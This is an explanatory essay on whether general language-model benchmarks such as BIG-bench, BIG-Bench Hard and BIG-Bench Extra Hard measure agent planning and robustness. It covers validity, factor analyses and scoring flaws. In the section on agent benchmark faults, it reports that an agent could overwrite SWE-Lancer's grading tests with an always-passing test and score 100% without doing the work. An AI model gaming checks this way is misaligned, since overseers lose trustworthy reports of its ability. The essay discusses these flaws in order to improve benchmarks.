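# Whether general benchmarks such as BIG-bench can measure planning and robustness in agents compared with human performance

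## BIG-bench, its successors and the claim to be tested

BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark) is a collection of more than 200 text tasks for language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Researchers published it in 2022 to find out what these models could do and to compare their results with people's. It has two harder successors, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) from 2022 and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) from 2025. Most tasks in these collections pose a question in text and check the reply against an answer key. Developers now also offer language models as agents, which write software, change bookings and handle files on a user's behalf. A high score on a general test might also indicate how well an agent plans, how robustly it acts and how close it comes to a person doing the same work, but that inference rests on assumptions that need to be examined.

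### Two ways of testing a model

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) defines a benchmark as a curated set of questions and answers that gives an objective measure of a model's performance. Each question or task instance is an item. In one BBH item, printed in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), the model has to evaluate "not ( ( not not True ) )". The two inner negations cancel, leaving "not True", so the answer is False.

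In a static benchmark, the model receives a fixed question and gives one answer, which doesn't affect what comes next. BBH and BBEH are entirely static, and so is most of BIG-bench. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, used an extreme form of this format. According to Kearns, its software recorded which answer letter the model rated most probable on BBH, without having the model write anything.

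An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. A language model alone produces only text, so an agent needs a harness, which some developers call a scaffold. This is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. An agent benchmark runs the model and harness in an environment over many steps and scores the outcome. In the airline part of the Tau2 benchmark, for example, a simulated customer wants to change a booking. The agent has to find out what the customer needs, look up the reservation and check the request against the airline's rules. It then changes the record or refuses, and software checks the result.

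The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI builds its training tasks for agents from a problem, an environment and a verification system (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). A BBH item has a problem and a simple verification system, its answer key, but no environment. A wrong answer therefore does not affect the next question, whereas an agent that cancels the wrong booking has to continue with the customer's flight gone.

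### How BIG-bench was assembled

Before 2022, the common tests for language models each covered a fairly narrow skill. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's site, lists SuperGLUE, SQuAD2.0 and GSM8K as the benchmarks that BIG-bench's creators found too narrow. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school arithmetic problems. Models trained on internet text had begun to show unexpected abilities, and the creators wanted a test broad enough to detect such abilities as they appeared.

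BIG-bench's creators collected tasks from across the research community. Kearns counts 204 tasks by 450 authors at 132 institutions, including teams from OpenAI and Google. The ten selection criteria included that a task make sense to humans, that the models of the day fail at it, and that it be "not solvable by memorizing the internet", in the words of *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*. The tasks vary widely. In one, the model must find the single winning move in a chess position. In another, it must name a film from a row of emojis, and in a third it plays a role in a mock courtroom trial. Other tasks pose problems from biology and physics or probe for social bias. The creators meant the tasks for testing, not training, and put a marker string in the files so that developers could filter them out of training data.

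In the first round of tests, each model received a new question, preceded by either a few worked examples or none. The creators tested OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's PaLM and several varieties of another Google model, BIG-G, in a range of sizes. They also gave the tasks to a team of human raters, who could search the internet.

Larger models generally did better, though by less than one might expect from their size. On multiple-choice tasks, BIG-G averaged nearly 33% with a few million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and around 42% with more than a hundred billion. No model of any size beat the best human rater on any task, but models did beat the average rater on a few. On multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, for example, the best model scored around 76% and the average rater roughly 61%.

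### The selection of BIG-Bench Hard

The researchers who made BBH wanted to isolate the BIG-bench tasks on which models still fell short. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, they removed every task that had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human baseline (a measured human result on the same items). They kept only tasks that used multiple choice or exact match as their metric, so software can grade everything in BBH by comparing a reply with a key. Finally, they dropped each task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater, which left 23 tasks. This last filter would have ruled out the questions on Hindu mythology, for example.

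They drew a random sample of up to 250 questions from each subtask, for 6,511 in all by Kearns's count. The total is more than 250 for each of the 23 tasks because two of them, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, come in three levels of complexity and have 750 questions each.

BBH's tasks fall roughly into two groups. Some are traditional language problems, such as working out a date from a short description or detecting sarcasm (the Snarks task). The rest are closer to small algorithms, such as evaluating a Boolean expression or following a list of steps and turns to find where a walker ends up.

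The "Hard" in BIG-Bench Hard means that the models reported in 2022 had not beaten the average human rater on these 23 tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers got this result by asking the models for an answer directly, and that this method soon became less common.

### Saturation and BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Scores on BBH rose quickly, partly because of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. By early 2025 the best models had scored above 90% on BBH and close to the maximum on many of its tasks. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that top models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

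A related effect appears at lower scores in DeepSeek-AI's own results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares three base models, which have learned from a mass of text but have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. On BBH, the older DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 87.6%, and the new V4-Flash and V4-Pro score 86.9% and 87.5%. But V4-Pro scores much higher than V3.2 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall (55.2% against 28.3%), and on LongBench-V2, which tests the use of long documents (51.5% against 40.2%). The BBH scores do not reflect these gains, even though they are low enough to leave room for improvement.

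*SUPERNOVA* (2026), a paper on training models for general reasoning, likewise describes BBH as saturated for most modern models. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which had run BBH and five other tests on 4,576 models, stopped taking submissions in March 2025. According to Kearns, its creators considered it obsolete because models were improving in reasoning and in agentic abilities that the six tests did not assess. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds more generally that evaluations meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months.

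BBEH followed in 2025, replacing each of BBH's 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) describes the tasks as ranging from formal deduction and causal analysis to finding errors and understanding long texts.

The designers also chose a stricter way of adding up the results, an adjusted harmonic mean of the accuracies on the separate tasks. For accuracies a₁ to aₙ the plain harmonic mean is

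n / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₙ),

and low values pull it down hard. A model with 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% and a harmonic mean of 18%. The adjustment keeps a single zero from reducing the whole score to zero. A micro average is more lenient. It is simply the share of all questions that the model gets right, so strong tasks can make up for weak ones.

The choice of average matters because published BBEH scores do not all use the same one. At launch, the best reasoning model scored 44.8% by harmonic mean, and *SUPERNOVA* reports 50% for strong reasoning models such as Gemini and OpenAI's o3. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a much higher score of 74.4% for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, a family of Google DeepMind models that anyone can download. That score is a micro average, so the increase from 44.8% to 74.4% overstates the progress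 by an unknown amount.

The scores within the Gemma report use the same kind of average, and they show a clear rise from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scores 19.3%. Some of the difference may come from a new thinking mode, in which Gemma 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers. The smaller Gemma 4 versions score 64.8%, 53.0%, 33.1% and 21.9%, so BBEH still separates models of different strength, which BBH no longer does well.

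DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives BBEH scores of 25.4%, 29.8% and 27.2% for three base models that score between 86.1% and 87.5% on BBH. These BBEH scores do not justify ranking the models far below Gemma 4, because they come from base models answering after a single worked example. On Arena, where people vote blind between two models' replies, the finished DeepSeek V4 Pro and the largest Gemma 4 are nearly level, with ratings of 1456 and 1451.

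General model reports still include BBH and BBEH, often as a check on unfinished models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, includes BBH among ten measures taken after each stage of mid-training, the phase between initial large-scale training on text and final tuning. The BBH scores in its comparison range from 84.2% to 92.0%. DeepSeek-AI uses BBH and BBEH on base models, and Google DeepMind reports BBEH for finished ones. The original BIG-bench appears neither in DeepSeek-AI's base-model tables nor in Gemma 4's main table of text benchmarks. For claims about agents, DeepSeek-AI instead cites Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and AutomationBench, and the Gemma report lists Terminal-Bench Hard and Tau2.

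### The inference from score to agent

Kearns observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Extended to agents, this habit produces the argument that if a model scores higher than its rivals and the human raters on BIG-bench or one of its successors, it will also plan better and act more robustly as an agent than those rivals or a person would. Planning means choosing and ordering actions to get from a present state to a goal. Robustness means keeping the same level of success across repeated runs and across changes in conditions that should not matter.

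The argument needs five premises.

1. Coverage: the items call for planning and robustness. This is false if a model can answer them without working out a sequence of actions, or if the test never checks whether success survives repetition and change.
2. Scoring: the score reflects the ability and not a flaw of the test. Lucky guesses, shortcuts in the wording or faulty grading would make this false if they moved scores by a meaningful amount.
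3. Transfer: models that score higher also act better as agents. This fails if a model's place in the ranking on general tests says little about its place on agent tasks.
4. Human comparability: the human figure is a fair counterpart to the model's. It is not if the people worked on other items or under other conditions, or if they differ in skill from those whose work an agent would do.
5. No prior exposure: the model had not met the items. Questions or answers in the training data would make this false, and so would a model's finding them during the test.

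These premises do not all support the same part of the conclusion. If the human score were not comparable, the ranking of models could still stand. If only some models had seen the test items, both that ranking and any comparison with people would be in doubt. A false premise would leave open whether a high-scoring model plans well or badly.

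## When a benchmark score measures an ability

The premises about coverage, scoring and transfer all concern the link between a score and an ability, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits such as openness to experience. They call such a trait a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct that people take it to measure. Planning and robustness are also constructs, so a high score on BBH is evidence about them only to the extent that BBH has construct validity for them.

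### The parts of construct validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, lists several kinds of validity, each of which needs its own evidence. A test has face validity if it looks like a test of the ability it is meant to measure. In GameTraversalBenchmark, which the review cites, a model has to find its way across two-dimensional game maps. The benchmark's makers present it as a test of planning, and most people would agree that it looks like one. That is weak evidence that it measures planning, because a model that had memorised the maps would also look as if it were planning.

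Content validity means that the tasks represent all the important aspects of the ability. Dr.Spider, for example, tests the robustness of models that turn plain-English questions into database queries. Such a model should handle both reworded questions and renamed database columns. A test that changed only the wording would leave out part of what users need, so it would have lower content validity.

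Convergent validity requires that tests of the same ability agree. If crossing game maps takes planning, models that do it well should also do well on other planning tests, such as drawing up a timetable. Discriminant validity requires that tests of the same ability agree more closely with each other than with tests of something else. If the map scores correlated just as strongly with scores on a history quiz, they would be evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks, not of planning. Kearns makes the same argument about mathematics tests, which should agree with one another more than with geography or history trivia.

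Predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance on something else that matters. In WebShop, an agent carries out shopping requests collected from real people on a mock website. The WebShop score has predictive validity if agents that score higher also buy the right product more often in a real shop. Establishing this requires results from a real shop.

### Reliability

A test is reliable if its scores are consistent, so that repeating it, or replacing half the items with similar ones, would leave the models in about the same order. A ten-thousand-question quiz on capital cities would be extremely reliable but wouldn't measure planning. An unreliable test can't be valid, however, because a score that is mostly noise won't correlate strongly with anything.

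Benchmarks for language models have high internal consistency, a statistic that reaches 1 when all the items of a test rank the test-takers identically. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, calculated it for 12 tests and found a median of 0.97. For the parts of a standard adult intelligence test, the manual gives an average of 0.88, and Ilić and Gignac think that 0.75 to 0.80 is closer to what people get in practice. They explain the difference by noting that benchmarks have many more items (a median of 300) and that models don't get tired or distracted. They also dropped some items that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test, which raises the benchmark figure.

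Internal consistency compares different items within a single run, so it does not show whether a model that has solved a problem once would solve it again, and it is not a measure of robustness.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers attend to validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189 papers. Screening with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed these to 522, of which 29 expert reviewers kept 445. Each of these papers introduced a new benchmark of model capabilities or substantially changed an old one, and reported results for language models.

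Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a definition that most researchers would accept. The ability was a composite in 61.2% of cases. AgentBench, for instance, tests "agentic capabilities", which include recognising what a user wants and producing output in the right structure. A single score for a composite ability can't show which part a model lacks.

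Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid. About a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others of similar abilities, which a check of convergent validity requires, and 32.4% compared it with a human baseline. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

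These percentages are probably somewhat imprecise. Two reviewers read a random sample of 46 papers independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and those benchmarks may be better or worse.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability precisely and measure its components separately.
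2. Keep other skills out of the score. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 21.1% demanded a specific output format, which can itself trip up a model.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task. A mathematics exam that students sit without calculators has convenient numbers in it, so a good score there would not predict success with awkward ones.
4. State the limits of reused data. This applies to BBH, whose items all come from BIG-bench.
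5. Check for contamination and hold some items back.
6. Report uncertainty and justify the sample size.
7. Study the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
8. Argue openly for the benchmark's validity, including its trade-offs.

They then apply the list to GSM8K. They find it a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people use the result to make claims about "logical reasoning". Inferring planning ability in agents from BBH scores is a much larger extrapolation.

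### The latent factor model

Convergent and discriminant validity are claims about correlations, so researchers can test them once many models have taken many tests. The standard tool is the latent factor model,

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one model's scores on p tests, and f is a shorter list of its levels on k hidden factors. L is a table of loadings with p rows and k columns, which gives the strength of the link between each test and each factor. The last term, e, is the error that belongs to each test alone, from confusing instructions for example. For a single test and two factors, A and B, the equation becomes

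score = (loading on A × level of A) + (loading on B × level of B) + error.

Suppose the loadings on A and B are 0.8 and 0.1. A model that is one unit higher on A will score 0.8 higher on average, while an extra unit of B adds 0.1. The researcher has only the scores, so software searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations among them.

If planning were a distinct ability, planning tests would all have high loadings on one factor (convergent validity) and other tests would have low loadings on it (discriminant validity). In an exploratory analysis, any test can load on any factor, whereas in a confirmatory one the researcher uses a theory to set some loadings to zero beforehand. An exploratory analysis produces only numbers, so the researcher has to judge what to call a factor, such as "reasoning", from the tests that load on it.

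### Kearns's factor analysis of BIG-Bench Hard

Kearns applied this model to BBH in a master's thesis at the University of Oxford. The scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard and cover 4,395 open models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The analysis uses 19 BBH subtasks because the leaderboard did not report the other four for every model.

Kearns first computed rank correlations between pairs of subtasks, which are 1 when the models rank in the same order on both and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The average over all pairs was 0.64. Penguins in a Table and Reasoning about Colored Objects, which both involve recalling attributes from a list, had a correlation of 0.93. Sports Understanding and Web of Lies had the lowest, at 0.11.

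Larger models tend to do better on everything, and that alone would produce positive correlations. Kearns therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to predict each subtask's score from the logarithm of the parameter count, then correlated what the curves left unexplained. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative. Model size explained 52% of the variation in Ruin Names but only 12% in Web of Lies.

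An ordinary factor analysis then produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the subtasks. Of the 19 subtasks, 15 loaded more heavily on this factor than on any other. Model size explained 47% of the differences between models on the factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor is mainly a proxy for size.

Kearns proposes an alternative, the structured capabilities model, which adds model size as an influence on the factors. It also replaces the straight-line relation between factors and scores with an S-shaped one, since accuracy can't rise above 100% and guessing keeps it from falling to zero. With these changes, there are three main factors instead of one dominant factor.

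| Version of the model | Size included | Share of common variance for the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | no | 72%, 16% |
| S-shaped | no | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| S-shaped (structured capabilities) | yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The largest of the three factors loads on simple counting and parsing tasks, such as Object Counting and Boolean Expressions. The second loads on sarcasm, humour and causal judgement, and less strongly on logical deduction. The smallest loads on Temporal Sequences and Tracking Shuffled Objects, which require a model to track a changing situation over several steps. This smallest factor is present mostly in the largest models.

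Kearns takes this as proof that model size created the illusion of a general factor. The middle row of the table counts against this. The S-shaped version without size has nearly the same three factors, so the change of curve must have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size made almost no difference to the shares. It did improve two standard measures that reward good fit and penalise complexity, but the version without size did better on measures of fit alone. The model also allows the three factors to correlate, and all three rise with size, so a more general factor could still lie behind them.

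Kearns also tested how well the factors predict scores, by leaving out each subtask in turn, using the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how the factors relate to it, and predicting the scores of the top 20%. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that has no error term and 3.561 for model size alone. The structured model did better than the existing method on 12 of the 19 subtasks. But the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), meaning that chance would often produce a gap at least this large between two equally good methods. About 70% of the average gain comes from one subtask, Temporal Sequences, so it would be unwise to rely on that gain.

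### One broad ability or better models all round

The best-known case for a general factor comes from psychology, where people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single factor, known as g, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in their scores. In a study published in *Intelligence*, Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in language models. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The correlations between the 12 tests were all positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

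The researchers had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, such as reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that model did not produce a usable solution. They ended up with the general factor and one factor for knowledge and reading combined. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and none was a good test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. They therefore call the general factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, the result of extensive study.

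*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) includes commercial models and accounts for their release dates. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, a single component explained 90% of the variance. (A component is similar to a factor but has no separate error term, which tends to make its share larger.) Newer models are better at nearly everything, so Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark's scores, and the share fell to 77%.

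He also compared two generations of models. The share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 77% for those released in the following six months. He attributes the drop to developers starting to specialise, but each group had only seven models, so this is at most suggestive.

Krakauer also argues for specialisation on the grounds that most of the correlations between benchmarks turn negative once he removes the general component. He infers that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the average correlation would be about −0.25 whether or not models specialise, because the five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. Krakauer reports an average of −0.24. The pairs that stay positively correlated, competition mathematics with doctoral-level science and school arithmetic with programming,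 are more informative.

Model size doesn't fully explain the general factor. Kearns still finds an average correlation of 0.48 among models of equal size, and size explains only about half of the dominant factor in that analysis and about a quarter of Ilić and Gignac's. Release date doesn't account for the pattern either. But parameter count is a crude measure of what a developer puts into a model. Two models of the same size can differ in the amount and quality of their training text, and Ilić and Gignac could not get that information for enough models to test its effect. None of the three studies controls for size, date and training data together, so some models may do better on every test simply because they are better made.

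A broad ability is also only one possible cause of the correlations. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as a real capacity that explains why tests correlate. Psychologists have shown that the regularity can arise without the capacity. Each test may draw on a different sample of many small processes, with enough overlap between samples to make the scores correlate. Separate abilities may also help one another develop. Language models' scores can also correlate because the models learn from much the same internet text and developers tune them to the same well-known benchmarks.

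Both readings can be partly true. If a larger network gives a model a broad ability, controlling for size also removes part of that ability's effect on the scores. The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 therefore doesn't show how much of the general factor is spurious. Experiments would be more informative than further leaderboard data. For example, researchers could train a model on a single skill and test whether its other skills improve. Kearns acknowledges that the thesis can't establish causes and suggests intervening on the circuits inside a model that are linked to an ability.

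### Whether the general factor includes planning

Even a real general ability might have little to do with planning. A factor analysis can only find abilities that its tests draw on, and none of the tests in these three analyses requires a model to choose a series of actions in an environment. Krakauer collected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test that models usually take as agents, but he had them for only 21% of his models and left them out of the factor analysis. Kearns's third factor comes closest to planning. A planner may well need to keep track of shuffled objects, but the question in the BBH task already lists every swap, so the model has no actions to choose.

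Overall BBH scores also correlate strongly with scores on quite different tests. In Krakauer's data, the correlation is 0.96 with both MMLU and GSM8K, although some correlations in that set are based on as few as five models. If BBH measured planning specifically, its scores should agree less closely with those on MMLU, which tests school and university subjects.

Factors also describe how models differ, not how good they are. If every model in the sample planned equally badly, planning would cause no differences in the scores, so no factor could reflect it. The general factor could still be as strong as it is now.

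To show that the general factor includes planning, researchers would have to give the same models several planning tests along with tests of other abilities. High loadings for the planning tests on the general factor would be evidence that it includes planning. If those tests also correlated with one another more than the general factor can explain, planning might be a separate ability. Researchers could also check whether general scores correlate with scores on agent benchmarks, but an agent can fail for reasons other than poor planning.

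Robustness is a harder case because the latent factor model excludes it by design. When a model gets a question right in one wording and wrong in another, the analysis assigns the difference to the error term e to get cleaner factors. But anyone assessing an agent's robustness needs to measure that difference. Bean and colleagues recommend including the same item in several wordings, which would let a benchmark report this variation as a result.

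## How guessing, shortcuts and faulty grading distort scores

A factor analysis takes the scores as given, but a model can gain or lose points for reasons unrelated to ability. It may guess correctly, exploit a pattern in the questions or give a right answer that the grading software rejects. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems in BBH before building its replacement.

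### Flaws in BIG-Bench Hard

Eight of BBH's 23 tasks have only two possible answers, and another five have at most five, so a model can score fairly high by guessing at random. Based on the option counts Kearns lists for 19 subtasks in the Open LLM Leaderboard's version, random guessing would average about 30%.

A model can also answer some items by using a shortcut. In the Geometric Shapes task, the model reads a line of drawing commands and must name the resulting shape. The letter L stands for "draw a straight line to this point". Whenever an item contained three L commands, the answer was "triangle", so a model could count the Ls and ignore the coordinates. A model that did this would also call an open zigzag of three lines a triangle.

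The other two flaws limit what a score means even when a model solves the problems without guessing or shortcuts. BBH's inputs average 700 characters, or a little over 100 words, and most items take only a few steps of reasoning. BBH therefore hardly tests whether a model can read long files and keep track of what it did dozens of steps earlier, as an agent may have to.

Bad questions seem to be a smaller problem, at least in Object Counting, Logical Deduction and Navigate, three BIG-bench tasks that are also in BBH. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues gave several leading models 200 questions from each task and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed nine of the 600 questions (1.5%), all from the same task, because they were too poorly written to keep, and found no wrong answers in the key for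 the rest. The true number of bad questions may be higher, because this method misses any bad question on which every model agrees with the key. Errors at this rate hardly matter when models score 60%, but they could change the ranking of two models that score 97% and 98%.

### The correction for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses on the rest, where each guess has a probability c of being right. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the standard correction for guessing:

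k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c).

With two options, the chance of guessing correctly, c, is 0.5. An accuracy of 75% then gives (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, so the model answered half the questions correctly without guessing. With five options, c is 0.2, and the same accuracy gives (0.75 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.69.

On a single task, correcting for guessing doesn't change the order of the models, since it applies the same subtraction and division to every score, but it does widen the gaps between them. If people score 90% and a model scores 75% on a two-option task, the gap is 15 points before correction. The corrected scores are 80% and 50%, so the gap doubles to 30 points.

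The formula assumes that a model either works out the answer or guesses evenly among all the options, which is often wrong. A model that can rule out three of five options will guess right half the time, and the formula counts some of those lucky guesses as answers the model worked out. Models can also favour one answer. In BoardgameQA, a BBEH task, the model has to say whether a statement is proved, disproved or unknown given a set of facts and rules. The correct answer is "unknown" for only a third of the items, but OpenAI's GPT-4o gave it 82.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 41.0%, which corrects to about 0.12. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that models often failed to find an existing proof and then answered "unknown".

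No such formula can correct for a shortcut. A model that counts Ls gets the triangles right every time, so it scores the same on them as a model that follows the lines.

### The construction of BIG-Bench Extra Hard

BBEH's 23 tasks have 200 questions each, except for one with 120, for a total of 4,520. In the new Geometric Shapes task, one set of commands can draw several shapes, and some commands aren't part of any shape. Temporal Sequences, which used to involve one person's schedule, now requires the model to find a meeting time that fits several calendars.

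Guessing is much less effective on BIG-Bench Extra Hard than on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). Random answers get 8.4% of the questions right. The average input is about six times as long as in BBH. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, also writes answers about seven times as long, which Kazemi and colleagues take as a rough sign that the tasks need more reasoning.

To set the difficulty, the researchers revised or replaced each task until two reference models both scored below 70% on it. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and an experimental Gemini "Thinking" model with extra training in working through a problem before answering.

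The researchers first made the expressions in the Boolean Expressions task much longer, but the reference model still scored well. When they read its answers, they found that it was turning each expression into a line of Python code, so the length made little difference. They then replaced some of the words "True" and "False" with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate.

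Kazemi and colleagues kept changing the tasks until two Gemini reference models did badly, which biases the benchmark towards those models' weaknesses. They point out that if their reference model had not used code, they might have stopped at the longer expressions, and the task would have been too easy for any model that used code. The method may also make comparisons with other models unfair to the two reference models. The Gemini Thinking model scored 20.2% on the finished benchmark, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 44.8%. Some of that gap may come from the method, but the published results do not show how much.

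The tasks were also hard for other models. In the launch results, o3-mini scored above 70% on five of the 23 tasks, DeepSeek R1 on three and the rest on none. But a score of 45% on BBEH does not mean that a model can solve 45% of reasoning problems in general, because the researchers chose these problems for their difficulty.

Choosing test items that models fail can also select items with wrong answer keys, because correct answers to those items are marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled twice. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of the 50,000 images in the validation set, but for 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

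BBEH is probably much less exposed to this problem because its developers made whole tasks harder instead of selecting individual items that models missed. In several tasks, a program generates the question, so the right answer follows from how the question was built. The risk is greater in a task such as picking the funniest caption for a cartoon, where the answer key depends on people's taste. BBH had some protection because its filter compared models with human raters, and a wrong key would have lowered the raters' scores too.

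### How the choice of average changes the ranking

BBEH's overall score is an adjusted harmonic mean of its task accuracies, so low accuracy on individual tasks lowers it sharply. BBEH adds 1 percentage point to each accuracy before taking the mean and doesn't subtract it afterwards, so a model that got every question wrong would score 1%.

Suppose model A scores 80% on one task and 0% on another, and model B scores 30% on both. A's ordinary average is 40%, higher than B's 30%. The adjustment adds one percentage point to each accuracy, giving 81 and 1 for A, and 31 and 31 for B. A's harmonic mean is then 2 / (1/81 + 1/1), or about 2%, and B's is 31%.

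Something similar happened with real models at BBEH's launch:

| Model | Type | Micro average | Adjusted harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | reasoning | 54.2% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | reasoning | 34.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | general-purpose | 23.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | general-purpose | 22.3% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | general-purpose | 19.7% | 8.0% |
| Random answers | | 8.4% | 2.4% |

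DeepSeek R1 scores well above every general-purpose model on micro average, but below Gemini 2.0 Flash and even the smaller Flash-Lite on harmonic mean.

R1's harmonic mean is lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash's mainly because R1 got no questions right on two tasks, Object Properties and Temporal Sequences. Four more correct answers out of 4,520, two on each of these 200-question tasks, would have raised its harmonic mean from 6.8% to about 9.7%, almost level with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

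Those zeros may not reflect bad reasoning. Kazemi and colleagues found that models scoring below chance had mostly reached the limit of what they could usefully write and begun to produce nonsense, so there was no final answer to grade. It is reasonable to count this as failure, because an agent that never finishes is useless to its user, but the score doesn't distinguish it from choosing a wrong meeting time.

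I wouldn't read much into a harmonic mean below 10% for this reason.

### Design faults in agent benchmarks

Agent benchmarks avoid some of BBH's flaws, since agents can rarely complete a task such as booking a flight by guessing between two options. But they are harder to grade, because an agent produces an altered database or a piece of software, and someone has to write a program to check whether the result counts as success.

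Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a trustworthy result. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question, and outcome validity means that the agent passes if and only if it has solved the task. They applied a checklist based on these conditions to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity and all ten with how they reported results.

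In 38% of the airline tasks in Tau-bench, the predecessor of Tau2, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the booking is unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves the booking unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks and scores 38%. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The do-nothing score is like the chance level on a multiple-choice test, and without it a reader might take 35% as a sign of some skill with airline rules.

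Other faults can produce even higher scores. SWE-Lancer, which tests software development, kept its grading tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace them with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any work. KernelBench checks code for graphics processors on random numbers, but always in arrays of the same shape, so code that would fail on other shapes can pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstates the rate of correct code by 31 percentage points.

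Faults can also lower scores. OSWorld tests agents on operating a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. By the time Zhu and colleagues checked, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, lowering the best open-source agent's score in that section by 28 points. Readers therefore can't assume that all agent scores are too high.

The checklist includes clearing out old data between tasks, keeping the answers where the agent can't reach them, and running a reference solution to prove each task is possible. It also recommends investigating odd results, such as agents that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones. Some developers now report how their benchmarks measure up to the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published scientific models, describes how a separate agent computes the scores on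 data that the tested agent never sees. The paper names the lack of a human-researcher baseline as its main gap.

Careful human review can still miss faults in a benchmark. ScienceAgentBench's creators and nine subject experts had checked its 102 scientific data analysis tasks in several rounds. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare each task's instructions with its reference solution, grading script and software environment. They found 12 faults, all of which the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the agent had to list drugs by their chemical notation, but the grading script searched the list for names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

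Tu and colleagues also tried the method on 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench. Experts had already reviewed all 50 and revised the question, the answer or both in 17 of them. Five models together found 83.3% of the 24 issues the experts had identified, for under $15. Such an audit is therefore cheap enough to run before a benchmark is released, but people still have to check the findings because some may be false alarms.

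### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

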